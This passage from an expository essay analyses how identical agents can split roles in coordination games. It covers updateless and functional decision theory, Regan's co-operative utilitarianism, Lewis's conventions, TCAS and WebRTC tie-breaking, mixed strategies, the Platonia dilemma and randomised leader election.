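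These beliefs drop the assumption that caused problems for Dai's agent, that the copies' acts are linked symmetrically. In the control game, the north engineer has *q* = 0 and the south engineer has *q* = 1, and even a causal agent would act correctly on these beliefs. Being certain no longer makes the beliefs false here, because the engineers have different inputs and so can act differently.

How the copies came to have that pair of beliefs still needs explaining. The reverse pair, in which copy 1 takes B and copy 2 takes A, would have been just as accurate. If each copy instead believed that the other would choose A, both would choose B and both would be wrong. The beliefs solve the problem because somebody has already assigned the roles in them. Armstrong calls beliefs about how agents' decisions are connected "self-confirming linkings" if they come true when the agents hold them. He bases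 his theory on agents openly promising to act on such beliefs. The defence of UDT 1 is therefore correct but incomplete, because a designer would still need a way to produce matching beliefs. One way is to compare whole policies and break ties in a fixed order.

There is a related dispute about what UDT 1.1 adds. On one view, it selects between equilibria. In a game with common payoffs, the best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, because any change by one player that raised the payoff would produce a better joint policy. An agent that optimises the whole policy therefore chooses the best equilibrium, while an agent that optimises only its own act might get stuck in a worse one.

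On the other view, UDT 1.1 lets agents reach equilibria that they could not reach under UDT 1. Two games support this. In the first, Alice and Bob each press one of two buttons. They win $100 each if both press button 1, $200 each if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. This game has a good and a bad equilibrium, yet UDT 1 reaches the good one. Because both players receive identical inputs, an agent can prove that if its procedure returns 2, both players press 2.

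In the second game, an experimenter tells each player privately which button to press, and the instructions may differ. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100, and if neither does, they get nothing. Obeying is better whatever the other player does, so the game has only one equilibrium. But a version of UDT 1 that acts only on what it can prove gets stuck. Alice, told to press button 1, can't prove what happens if everyone given that instruction obeys, because Bob may have received the other instruction, and his response to that is a separate output of the procedure. Under UDT 1.1, she can evaluate the policy "obey, whatever the instruction", which covers both cases.

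People who favour the selection view can reply that an agent reasoning with probabilities would obey anyway, unless it thought that its own obedience made the other player's less likely. That is right, so the disagreement depends partly on whether the agent needs proofs or can act on probable beliefs. In Dai's own problem, considering whole mappings makes the two successful outcomes available to the agent, and the tie-breaking rule selects one of them.

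### Regan's co-operators

Moral philosophers had encountered a version of this problem thirty years earlier. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) imagines two agents called Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and cannot influence each other's choice. The table shows the total value of each outcome, which both agents care about equally.

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
| --- | --- | --- |
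| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

According to act utilitarianism, each person should do whatever has the best consequences in the circumstances. If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, both have acted correctly, since pushing alone would have lowered the total from 6 to 0. Yet the total is 4 units lower than if both had pushed, in which case they would also have acted correctly. The best outcome is therefore possible when everyone follows act utilitarianism, but it isn't guaranteed.

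Agreeing beforehand to push doesn't solve the problem, because if Whiff and Poof both break the agreement, each has still done the best thing given what the other did. Assuming that the other is equally likely to push or not doesn't always help either. With the payoffs in the table above, this assumption would lead both to push. But if Whiff's pushing alone were worth 5 instead of 0, Whiff would push and Poof wouldn't, and they would end up with 5.

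Whiff might try a bolder argument: "Poof is an act utilitarian, so if I push he will push, and if I don't he won't. Pushing gets us 10, so I should push." Regan rejects this because it assumes Poof will do the right thing *whatever Whiff does*, which seems to give Whiff control over Poof. If Poof can argue the same way, each one's act both determines the other's and is determined by it. An FDT agent would avoid this circle by treating both acts as results of one procedure and comparing the 10 from both pushing with the 6 from neither pushing. Neither player would need to influence the other. But this works only if Whiff and Poof run the same procedure, and Regan wanted a theory for people who might not.

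His next example is a role-splitting problem. If Whiff and Poof both push, the total is 3. If exactly one pushes it is 4, and if neither does it is 0. Dividing by 4 turns this into the control game with *c* = 3/4 and *d* = 0. Somebody might argue from symmetry that Whiff and Poof should do the same thing, so both should push. But then neither follows act utilitarianism, because either could have raised the total from 3 to 4 by not pushing. Both satisfy act utilitarianism only when exactly one of them pushes, and the theory doesn't determine which one should.

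Regan's remedy, *co-operative utilitarianism*, makes a procedure part of what morality requires. Each agent should:

1. be willing to take part in a joint attempt to produce the best consequences;
2. find out which others are willing and understand the situation, including who else is taking part;
3. find out how everyone else is behaving or is disposed to behave;
4. identify the best plan for the co-operators, given what the others will do;
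5. do its own part in that plan.

If Whiff and Poof both follow the rule, each recognises the other as a co-operator and both push. If Poof is stubborn and won't push, Whiff is a group of one, whose best plan is not to push. Regan calls a theory *adaptable* if the people who satisfy it, however many they are, produce the best results they can as a group given what everyone else does. *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, a short summary of the book, explains why act utilitarianism lacks this property. Act utilitarianism requires only that an agent perform the right act, for whatever reason, while Regan's theory requires agents to decide in a particular way.

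The plan in step 4 plays the same role as the mapping in UDT 1.1. It also has the same gap, because the control game has two best plans and co-operators need a way to pick one. Regan's procedure adds a check on who is taking part, whereas Dai assumed in UDT 1.1 that both copies were running the procedure.

That check is the difficult step. If Whiff and Poof each take the other for a non-co-operator, neither pushes, and each has responded correctly to what the other did. To avoid this, Whiff has to judge whether Poof is willing and whether Poof has judged Whiff correctly, which depends on what Poof thinks Whiff thinks, and so on. Regan doubts that anyone can hold an infinite series of such beliefs. He argues that co-operation needs only the first few, so long as nobody holds a false belief later in the series. He also notices that his rule could be circular. If Whiff must know what Poof will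 finally do before counting him as a co-operator, Whiff already knows enough to apply act utilitarianism and doesn't need the new rule. Regan devotes much of the rest of the book to answering this objection.

### Objections to FDT and the problem of recognising a copy

FDT appears to avoid Regan's regress by starting from the fact that two agents run the same procedure. Its critics question how an agent could know that fact and how it should reason from it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz published objections he had first made when refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal.

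One difficulty is that an FDT agent has to imagine its procedure returning an output that it does not return. If the procedure in fact returns "defer" on some input, then it is mathematically false that it returns "lead" on that input. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so supposing that the procedure returned "lead" would imply both that the copy led and that the copy deferred. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They consider the difficulty technical, since mathematicians already reason about what would be true if an unproved conjecture were false. That comparison suits an agent that is still deliberating and doesn't yet know its own output, but it is less convincing for one that has already predicted what it will do.

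Schwarz also asks whether an agent that supposes FDT gives a different answer to one problem may assume that FDT's answers to other problems are unchanged. Dai's copy 1 faced this question when it wondered whether to hold copy 2's choice fixed. Choosing a whole policy avoids the question in that case, because each candidate mapping specifies both outputs. But the agent must still suppose that its procedure returns mappings that it doesn't return.

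Another objection is that the supposition is too broad. In Schwarz's case Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, while a follower of CDT in his place would decline and be happier. A reader replied under the post that the case fails if every generation is certain to choose alike, since some first ancestor would have had no such reason to have children. Schwarz answered that he meant the link to be probable rather than certain, and that he could see no sense in which FDT agents do better, even on average.

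The printed formula limits this reach somewhat, because the variable that an FDT agent sets includes the agent's own beliefs and observations. A father with different evidence would therefore be running the procedure on different inputs. But this narrow reading also separates the north and south engineers, who have different observations and need to co-ordinate. If the supposition is read broadly enough to cover both engineers, the question of who else it covers returns.

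Schwarz would rather keep CDT and change what agents care about. Twins who each cared as much about the other's prison sentence as their own would co-operate in the prisoner's dilemma without a new decision theory. This is a reasonable answer to the prisoner's dilemma, but it can't help in the control game, where the agents already want the same thing. Whiff and Poof are equally unselfish, and they can still end up with 6 because altruism doesn't give them a way to allot roles.

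It is still unclear how to tell which agents count as running the same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph *G* as given, and say that inferring such dependencies from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Comparing the agents' designs may not settle the question, because two calculators can be built differently and compute the same function. Comparing their past behaviour may not settle it either, because two procedures can agree on a thousand inputs and differ on the next.

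*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) covers the clear cases, in which an FDT agent co-operates with its twin in a prisoner's dilemma but not with an agent that doesn't share its decision function. The paper also considers it an advantage of FDT that an agent can take account of decision functions that are merely similar to its own, but knowing that similarity matters doesn't give an engineer a number to use.

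In the control game she can at least calculate how confident she needs to be. Suppose she thinks the best mapping has north leading and south deferring, but she isn't certain that her colleague follows the same procedure. By the causal calculation, she should lead at the north sluice only if she is more than two-thirds confident that he will defer. At the south sluice she should defer as long as she is more than one-third confident that he will lead. Because a clash is worth −1 and a deadlock 0, an agent needs better evidence about its partner to lead than to defer. Two engineers who both have poor evidence will therefore both defer, even if each has correctly worked out that north should lead.

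## Assigning roles by labels, position or history

The rule that north leads and south defers works because each engineer can tell which sluice she controls. An agent using UDT 1.1 can find that rule by comparing whole policies, but people and machines more often get such rules from a custom, a manufacturer or a manager. Wherever the rule comes from, it relies on a *label*, a fact about an agent that a shared rule can use to determine that agent's action.

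### What a label has to do

A label breaks the symmetry between two agents if:

1. the agents' labels differ;
2. each agent knows both labels; and
3. both agents apply the same ordering to them.

Suppose the labels are numbers and the rule is "lead if your number is lower than the other agent's, and otherwise defer". If the numbers differ, exactly one agent leads and both get the full payoff of 1.

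The rule can fail if any one of these conditions is missing. If both agents are number 1, neither number is lower and both defer. If agent 1 wrongly believes that agent 2 is number 0, it defers, and so does agent 2, which has the numbers right. If agent 1 expects the lower number to lead while agent 2 expects the higher number to lead, both lead. If those expectations were swapped, both would defer.

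Sometimes an agent can determine its role from its own label alone. There are only two sluices, so an engineer at the north one knows her colleague is at the south one. With serial numbers, an aircraft's computer also needs the other aircraft's number to determine which is higher.

"I" and "you" don't work as labels when both agents use them, because each word refers to a different agent depending on who uses it. Here, agent A is number 1 and agent B is number 2.

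| Rule given to both agents | Who should lead, as A reads it | Who should lead, as B reads it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "You lead" | B | A | Both defer |
| "I lead" | A | B | Both lead |
| "Number 1 leads" | A | A | A leads |

Each agent is "I" to itself and "you" to the other, so a rule written with these pronouns gives both agents the same input. Numbering the agents gives them different inputs, because A finds that it is number 1 and B finds that it is number 2. A designer can check a rule by replacing every pronoun with a name, once from each agent's side, and comparing which leader each version picks. Some nouns, like pronouns, refer to a different agent depending on who uses them. "Let the stranger go first" fails because each of two strangers thinks the other is the stranger.

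A rule can safely contain "you" if it also contains a comparison that holds in only one direction, such as "lead if you are the older". Drivers in many countries give way to the vehicle on their right. When two cars reach a crossroads at right angles, only one has the other on its right, so only that one waits. The rule doesn't determine which car waits when two meet head-on in a narrow lane. If four cars arrive together, one on each road, every driver has a car on the right and all four wait. For more than two agents, the labels must rank them all in a single order, without cycles.

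### Kinds of label

Agents that have never met can still assign roles by the order of fixed identifiers, such as staff numbers or alphabetized names. This never produces a tie as long as the issuer keeps the identifiers unique. But the identifiers are usually unrelated to who ought to lead, and the same agent leads every time the same two meet.

An agent can read its position from its surroundings, so it doesn't have to remember it. Position may also matter to the task, since the engineer nearer the rising water may be able to act sooner. Arrival order is a position in a queue. It works well when a third party keeps the queue, but badly when two agents arrive so close together that each thinks it was first.

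Agents can assign roles based on a past interaction, such as which of them started the conversation. Nobody has to issue these roles, and they tend to move between the agents, so neither is always in charge. However, the agents must remember the interaction and describe it in the same way.

Of these options, a designated senior agent is the only one that a designer would normally choose for its judgement. A ship has a captain, and a developer running two copies of a language model can name one of them the manager. In *Convention*, a philosophical study of how people coordinate, Lewis (1969) describes firms that want to keep their prices in step. They can't legally agree on prices, but they can all follow one firm that changes its price first. However, if the senior agent is absent, an obedient junior may go on waiting for it.

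An agreement can give each person in a group a label that later passes to whoever takes that person's place, even after the group has forgotten the agreement. Lewis imagines four campers who keep searching the same ground for firewood, so they agree that Morgan will always go north, Jones east, Owen south and Griffith west. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, and Thomas, who never heard of it, has replaced Morgan. Thomas still goes north because he has the ground to himself there.

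### Lewis's telephone convention

In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off every local call after three minutes without warning. Both people wanted to reconnect, so one had to redial while the other waited. If both waited or both dialled, they stayed cut off. This is the control game with *c* and *d* both equal to 0 and a restored call worth 1.

When a telephone call was cut off, Oberlin residents came to follow the rule that the original caller redialed and the other person waited. Exactly one of the two people had placed the call, and both knew who, so the interrupted call gave them distinct labels. Residents also expected each other to apply the same rule. New residents heard about the rule or learned it by experience, and it lasted about a decade, until the telephone system stopped cutting calls off.

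Lewis points out that other rules would have done almost as well. The person who received the call could have redialled, or the person whose name came first alphabetically, or even the older person. The original caller was a slightly better choice because he might still remember the number, and at least knew where to find it. The age rule would also have failed between strangers who didn't know each other's ages. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, mention acquaintances who still follow the Oberlin rule on mobile phones, even though the person who received the call can now redial with one button. The rule is largely no longer more convenient, but each person still has a reason to follow it if they expect the other to.

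A *convention*, in Lewis's sense, is roughly a regularity that everyone in a recurring coordination problem follows, expects the others to follow, and prefers to follow if the others do. A convention therefore provides the shared ordering that labels need.

Describing the actions differently turns this role-splitting problem into a matching problem, as it does for the two people who meet in a corridor. Lewis replaces "redial" and "wait" with "redial if and only if you placed the call" and "redial if and only if you didn't", so that the two people have to choose the same action. But they can carry out either action only if they know who placed the call, so agents without such labels can't follow the rule.

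People without a settled rule often try to repeat what worked last time, and Lewis shows how this can go wrong. Suppose Ruth phoned Tom yesterday, the line went dead, and Ruth redialled. Today Tom phones Ruth and the line goes dead again. If they remember yesterday's success as "Ruth redialled", Ruth should redial today, but if they remember it as "the original caller redialled", Tom should.

| | Tom remembers "Ruth redialled" | Tom remembers "the original caller redialled" |
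| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ruth remembers "Ruth redialled"** | Ruth redials and they connect | Both redial |
| **Ruth remembers "the original caller redialled"** | Both wait | Tom redials and they connect |

Ruth and Tom both follow precedent in all four cells. More experience usually removes the ambiguity. If they know of many restored calls, some begun by Ruth and some by Tom, and the original caller redialled every time, only one of the two descriptions fits every call. They can know about different calls, as long as each has seen cases that fit the same pattern and expects that the other has too.

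### Focal points

Lewis took from Schelling the idea that people can coordinate without talking. Schelling gave people coordination problems and didn't let them communicate, and they often did much better than chance by picking the solution that stood out, which he called a *focal point*. According to Lewis, that solution could even be uniquely bad, provided everyone notices it and expects the others to notice it.

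A focal point is in effect a label on an option. It gives both agents the same reason to choose that option, which solves a matching problem but makes a role-splitting problem worse. If one exit of a railway station has a large clock over it, two friends who arranged to meet there without naming an exit can both go to the clock. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two robots that start between two charging bays, each with room for one robot. If one bay had a large clock over it, two identical robots drawn to clocks would both go there, and one would fail to charge.

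In a role-splitting problem, a whole assignment has to stand out, such as "the robot with the lower number takes the bay with the clock". The robots need numbers before they can use that assignment. Salience can still help them choose between "lower number first" and "higher number first", because that is a matching problem.

### Two aircraft that choose the same manoeuvre

TCAS is a system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. If two aircraft on a collision course both climb, they may still collide, so their computers have to choose different directions. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2011 guide to TCAS II version 7.1, hosted on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, explains how they do this.

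1. Each computer tracks the other aircraft and estimates the time until they are closest. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, it treats the other as a threat when that time falls below 35 seconds and their altitudes are also too close.
2. Before choosing a direction, it checks whether the other aircraft has already sent its choice. If so, it normally takes the opposite direction.
3. If it has received nothing, it predicts the vertical gap that climbing and descending would each produce. It generally picks the larger gap, but prefers not to cross the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so.
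4. It sends its choice to the other aircraft once a second, in the form of a restriction. An aircraft that has chosen to climb tells the other to choose only from the downward manoeuvres.

Usually one aircraft detects the threat slightly earlier, so it chooses whether to climb or descend and the other complements its choice. The label here is arrival order. Occasionally both detect the threat at the same moment and may both choose to climb. Each then receives a message restricting it to descending. If both obeyed, both would descend and the problem would start again.

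TCAS breaks this tie with a fixed identifier. Each aircraft's transponder, the radio that answers these messages, has an identifying number called a Mode S address. If both aircraft choose the same direction, the one with the higher address detects this and reverses its choice. For example, if aircraft 100 and 200 both chose to climb, aircraft 200 would descend and aircraft 100 would keep climbing. Combining the two labels is good design because arrival order reflects the situation when possible, and the address settles the cases where arrival order gives a tie.

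If the situation changes after the pilots have their instructions, the aircraft with the lower address can, from TCAS version 7.0 onwards, reverse its own direction and signal the other, which must then reverse too. TCAS allows only one such reversal per encounter, which prevents the endless switching that can occur when agents keep revising their choices.

Even when the roles are assigned correctly, a pilot may not follow the instruction. After airlines introduced version 7.0, two aircraft close in altitude sometimes both climbed or both descended because only one pilot did as instructed. Version 7.1 added logic to recognise this pattern and reverse the instructions.

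### Polite and impolite peers

WebRTC lets web browsers exchange video and sound directly, as in a video call. To set up or change a connection, one browser, or *peer*, sends an *offer* describing what it wants to exchange, and the other replies with an *answer*. If both send offers at once, neither is ready to answer, a collision engineers call *glare*. Bruaroey (2019), in *Perfect negotiation in WebRTC*, compares it to two friends who start talking at the same moment and each tell the other to go ahead, except that computers may keep doing so forever.

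The telephone convention can't help here, because in a collision both peers are the original caller. Bruaroey's solution gives them a separate label in advance. Both peers run the same code, but a variable called *polite* is true for one and false for the other. MDN's *Establishing a connection*, a guide for web developers, gives the full procedure:

1. A peer that wants to change the connection makes an offer and sends it.
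2. When an offer arrives, the peer checks whether it is already making one or waiting for an answer to one. If so, there has been a collision.
3. The impolite peer ignores the incoming offer and waits for an answer to its own.
4. The polite peer withdraws its own offer, accepts the incoming one and sends an answer.

The polite peer loses only a little time. Withdrawing an offer postpones its changes until the next negotiation, which begins automatically.

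Suppose a programmer makes both peers polite. Both send offers, and when each receives the other's, it withdraws its own, accepts the other's and sends an answer. Each then receives an answer to an offer it has already withdrawn, which produces an error. The peers now have different records of what they agreed, because each treats the other's offer as the one that succeeded. If both still have changes to make, they may send new offers at the same time and collide again.

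If both peers are impolite, each ignores the other's offer and waits forever for an answer. Neither makes a new offer, because the code starts one only when no negotiation is in progress. A system can therefore freeze because both agents insist on leading, so a designer can't assume that too much deference caused it.

MDN leaves the developer to decide which peer is polite. It suggests choosing the first peer to connect to the server that passes messages between them, or having the peers exchange random numbers. The server can determine the order of arrival more reliably than the peers, which may each identify themselves as the first to connect.

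### How labels fail

Duplicate labels bring back the original problem. If two aircraft had the same Mode S address and chose the same direction at the same moment, neither address would be higher, so neither aircraft would reverse. A forged label causes the same failure if it matches the other agent's. If the forged label is unique, the agents still take different roles, but the wrong one may lead. Agents with a common goal have little selfish reason to forge labels, but one that trusts its own judgement too much might do so with good intentions.

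If an agent is labelled number 1 and then copied exactly, both it and the copy will remember being number 1. Assigning roles by history has the same problem. If somebody copied Ruth, memories and all, just after she phoned Tom, both Ruths would remember placing the call, and if the line went dead both would redial. The designer can avoid this by numbering the agents after the copying, or by having them read their labels from something that isn't copied, such as the sluice each one controls.

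A label that only one agent can see works about half the time. Suppose the rule is that whichever engineer joined the company first leads, but only the north engineer knows who that is. Her colleague defers to be safe. If she joined first, she leads and they avoid the deadlock. If he did, she defers too, so neither leads and the streets flood.

The agents may also see the same labels but rank them differently, which is likely if different companies designed them. Qi and colleagues criticise fixed priorities for this reason, and note that two identical vehicles may each claim priority over the other. They cite reports of self-driving cars from one company blocking each other in narrow junctions and car parks. In their alternative, each vehicle keeps every workable way of passing open and adjusts to the other's movements until the two settle on one. This requires no agreed ranking, but the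 proof about identical inputs still applies. The method makes each vehicle very sensitive to small differences in the other's behaviour, so it needs some difference to start with.

A label that never fails can still put the wrong agent in charge. Only the aircraft with the lower Mode S address can start a later reversal, even though a lower address doesn't mean that it has better information about the encounter. In WebRTC this is almost harmless, because the polite peer's changes go through a moment later. It matters more when the agent that defers has to drop a better plan.

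In an invented example, the better of two plans is worth 1, the worse 0.8, and a deadlock 0. If the agent with the lower number has the better plan only three times in ten, letting it always lead gives an average of 0.86. Taking turns by odd and even dates gives 0.9, and always letting the other agent lead gives 0.94. All three are much better than a deadlock, so two agents with no better method should accept an arbitrary order. To get 1 every time, they would have to work out whose plan is better in each case, and they may disagree.

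## Assigning roles by chance

Two agents with no usable label can still split the roles if each tosses its own coin. Both follow the same rule, such as "lead if your coin lands heads", but one coin may land heads and the other tails. The proof that identical copies always act alike doesn't apply, because it covers only deterministic procedures. With fair coins the agents still clash a quarter of the time and deadlock a quarter of the time, so a reliable label is better. If one failure is worse than the other, they can make it rarer by using biased coins.

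### The best shared probability

Suppose each agent leads with probability *p*, independently of the other. Both lead with probability *p*², exactly one leads with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and both defer with probability (1 − *p*)². The average payoff is

V(*p*) = *cp*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) + *d*(1 − *p*)²

If a deadlock is worth 0, this simplifies to 2*p* − (2 − *c*)*p*². Its slope is 2 − 2(2 − *c*)*p*, which is zero when *p* = 1/(2 − *c*). The curve bends downwards because *c* is below 1, so this is the maximum. Substituting this *p* gives an average of 1/(2 − *c*), which equals *p* itself.

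When *c* is 0, the agents should each toss a fair coin, and they will average 1/2. The reservoir engineers, with *c* = −1, should each lead with probability 1/3, which is also the belief that left the causal engineer indifferent. They clash one time in nine, deadlock four times in nine and split the roles four times in nine, so they average 4/9 − 1/9 = 1/3.

When *d* can take any value below 1, the same steps give

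*p* = (1 − *d*) / (2 − *c* − *d*)

V = (1 − *cd*) / (2 − *c* − *d*)

This table applies the formulas to earlier examples, with invented payoffs for the surgeons and the neighbours.

| Problem | *c* | *d* | Best probability of leading | Average payoff | Best payoff without chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XOR game | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reservoir engineers | −1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
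| Two surgeons | −10 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Regan's role-splitting example | 0.75 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Neighbours who see a fire | 0.99 | −10 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Mixing beats always deferring by (1 − *d*)²/(2 − *c* − *d*) and always leading by (1 − *c*)²/(2 − *c* − *d*). Both amounts are positive whenever *c* and *d* are below 1, so some randomness helps on average. For the neighbours it helps by less than 0.00001, so a designer would sensibly tell both to telephone.

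### Whether one agent would do better to deviate

If the south engineer leads with probability 1/3, the north engineer gets an average of 1/3 whether she leads or defers, so she gains nothing by abandoning the coin on her own. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* proves more generally that in any common-payoff game, a locally best symmetric strategy is a Nash equilibrium. "Symmetric" means that interchangeable players use the same strategy, and "locally best" means that no small change they all make together would raise the payoff.

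The proof works by contradiction. For two players it goes like this:

1. Suppose one player could gain an average of *g* by switching to some act while the other stayed with the shared strategy.
2. Let both players keep the shared strategy but switch to that act with a small probability *ε*.
3. With probability 2*ε*(1 − *ε*), exactly one of them switches, which gains *g*.
4. With probability *ε*², both switch, which may lose some amount *L*.
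5. The overall change is 2*ε*(1 − *ε*)*g* − *ε*²*L*. However large *L* is, this is positive once *ε* is small enough, because *ε*² shrinks much faster than *ε*.
6. A small shared change has therefore raised the payoff, so the original strategy was not locally best.

For example, if both engineers follow the rule "always defer", either one could gain 1 by leading instead, so both should sometimes lead. If each leads one time in a hundred, their average payoff rises from 0 to 0.0197.

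The theorem implies that once programmers have trained a team of agents to share one strategy and reached a local optimum, they have to retrain at least two agents to improve the team's result.

A symmetric equilibrium is not always a maximum, as the same paper shows with two self-driving taxis. One group of passengers is going home and another is going to work, and each group is so large that it needs both taxis. If each taxi tosses a fair coin to choose a group, neither can improve the result by changing its strategy alone. Yet one half is the worst probability they could share, and they would do better if both always took the group going home. A designer who finds a symmetric equilibrium therefore still has to check that it is a maximum.

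Even the best mixed strategy is fragile if the agents' strategies start to differ. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* also proves that, outside certain degenerate games, a locally best symmetric strategy remains locally best under small changes that differ between players if and only if it is deterministic. Suppose the north engineer leads with probability 1/3 + *x* and the south engineer with probability 1/3 − *x*. Their average payoff is then 1/3 + 3*x*², so any difference between their probabilities raises it.

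That can help, because agents that learn separately may move from the mixed strategy to one where one leads and the other defers. But if each engineer watches a few of the other's choices and concludes that the other leads slightly less than a third of the time, each has a reason to lead every time, and they clash.

The researchers tested how common this fragility is by generating games with two to five players and two to five actions, and searching each for its best symmetric strategy. When they drew the payoffs at random, the best strategy they found was mixed, and so unstable, in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the game's size. It was always stable in games whose highest payoffs required everyone to choose the same action.

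The equilibrium result still holds approximately when the agents want slightly different things. If each agent's payoff is within some small amount of the common payoff, neither can gain more than twice that amount by deviating. The engineers' slight preferences for their own plans therefore give them little reason to abandon the coin.

Chance can also be combined with private information. In another of the paper's examples, two robots reach a resource that only one can use. Each privately knows whether its need is high, making the resource worth 6, or low, making it worth 4, and the two are equally likely. If both robots are cautious, one of them gets the resource at random, and if both are aggressive, they destroy it. In the best shared policy, a robot with low need is always cautious and a robot with high need is aggressive one time in six. The paper gives this policy a value of about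 4.28, which must be a slip, because always being cautious is worth 5. The correct value from the stated payoffs is 5.04. Labelling the robots works better than randomizing in this example. If one designated robot is aggressive whenever its need is high and the other never is, the value rises to 5.25.

### The Platonia dilemma

With more than two agents, each one must be less likely to lead. In *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, Hofstadter (1983) imagined a letter from a trillionaire named S. N. Platonia to twenty leading rational thinkers. Each may send a telegram with just their name on it, but they may not consult each other. If exactly one telegram arrives by noon the next day, its sender gets a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody gets anything.

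If all twenty reason alike and reach a definite answer, they either all send a telegram or all stay silent, and they lose both ways. Suppose instead that each of *n* people sends one with probability *p*. There are *n* people who might be the only sender, and each is the only sender with probability *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, so the chance of success is

S(*p*) = *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

The slope of S is *n*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻²(1 − *np*), which is zero at *p* = 1/*n*. Each thinker should therefore roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram on one particular number. Together they send one telegram on average, but exactly one arrives with probability 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.377. None arrives about 36% of the time, and more than one arrives about 26% of the time.

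As *n* grows, the chance of success falls towards 1/*e*, or about 36.8%, so a thousand players would do almost as well as twenty. The rule also works fairly well when players misjudge how many of them there are. Twenty players would succeed 31% of the time if each believed there were forty, and 27% of the time if each believed there were ten.

Only the sender gets the money, so the thinkers don't share a goal as the engineers do. But each thinker's chance of winning is one twentieth of the group's chance of success, so the same probability of sending is best for all of them.

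*Scientific American* later ran a related contest with real readers, who behaved very differently. The prize was a million dollars divided by the number of entries, and a reader could claim any number of entries on one postcard. If every reader had rolled a many-sided die and submitted one entry only if it came up 1, the winner could have expected a large prize. Many readers instead claimed astronomically large numbers of entries, which reduced the prize to a tiny fraction of a cent. They were competing with each other, and nothing made them follow a shared procedure.

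When there are many agents, it may be safest not to split roles at all. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* describes ten robots that each choose action *a*, *b* or *c*. They get a reward of 1 if all choose *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*, and 0 otherwise. If each robot tried for the higher reward by choosing *b* with probability 1/10 and *c* otherwise, they would get it only 39% of the time, so they should all choose *a*.

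### Trying again

Many failures can be retried. Suppose *c* and *d* are both 0, a clash or a deadlock merely wastes a round, and both agents can see that they failed. Each agent tosses a fair coin every round until exactly one of them leads. Each round fails with probability 1/2, so the chance of still being stuck after *k* rounds is 1/2ᵏ. They need two rounds on average, and the chance of still being stuck after ten is less than one in a thousand.

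Delay may have a cost. Let each round of delay multiply the eventual payoff by a discount factor *δ* between 0 and 1. The agents succeed at once with probability 1/2, and otherwise face the same problem one round later:

V = 1/2 + (1/2)*δ*V, so V = 1/(2 − *δ*)

With *δ* = 0, the agents have only one attempt and average 1/2. With *δ* = 0.9, they average 0.91, and their average approaches the full payoff of 1 as *δ* approaches 1 and delay matters less.

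The reservoir engineers can retry after a deadlock but not after a clash, because opening both sluices floods the valley. The chance to retry gives a deadlock a value above 0. Replacing *d* with *δ*V in the general formula and taking *δ* = 0.9 gives V = 2/3, with each engineer leading with probability 1/6 in any one round. Being able to retry halves each engineer's probability of leading in a round and doubles their average payoff.

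Agents that meet repeatedly need chance to separate their roles only once. After a round in which one led and the other deferred, their different actions distinguish them, and both can follow the rule "If exactly one of us led last time, repeat your own last action. Otherwise, toss again." If *c* and *d* are 0 and every round brings a new task, the discounted average per round under this rule is 1/(2 − *δ*), or 0.91 when *δ* = 0.9. Agents that tossed again for every task would average 1/2.

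*Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) characterises the best strategies for repeated games of this sort, in which players have identical preferences but don't know how their partners will choose between equally good equilibria. That uncertainty limits the joint actions they can arrange. In the control game, for instance, two such players can't arrange to do opposite things in the first round. In some of the paper's examples, players use precedents as focal points to coordinate and then to stay coordinated.

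A useful precedent can even be worth an immediate loss. Haller and Crawford give examples in which players hoping to create one sometimes choose a dominated strategy in the early rounds, meaning one that does worse than some alternative whatever the partner does. Haller and Crawford show that optimal play is still consistent with subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing its plan at any stage, whatever has happened so far.

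As with Ruth and Tom's telephone calls, a precedent helps only if both agents continue it in the same way. If the agent that led last time leads again while the agent that deferred switches roles, both lead.

### Electing a leader by lot

In the Platonia dilemma, a round in which several people send telegrams is wasted. Itai and Rodeh's algorithm in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks* uses such rounds to reduce the number of candidates. It elects a leader in a ring of *n* identical processors that act in step, know *n*, and each have an independent random number generator.

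1. At the start, all *n* processors are active.
2. In each phase, every active processor becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*, where *a* is the number of active processors.
3. Each candidate sends a token round the ring. By counting the tokens that pass, every processor learns how many candidates there are.
4. If there is one candidate, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only they remain active for the next phase. If there are none, the active processors try again.

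The first phase is the Platonia dilemma with *n* players. If every processor re-entered after each failure, a large ring would need about 2.72 phases on average. Itai and Rodeh prove that reducing the number of contenders lowers this to about 2.44, and that the average is below *e* for a ring of any size. On average, one processor sends a token in each phase, so the election takes little communication.

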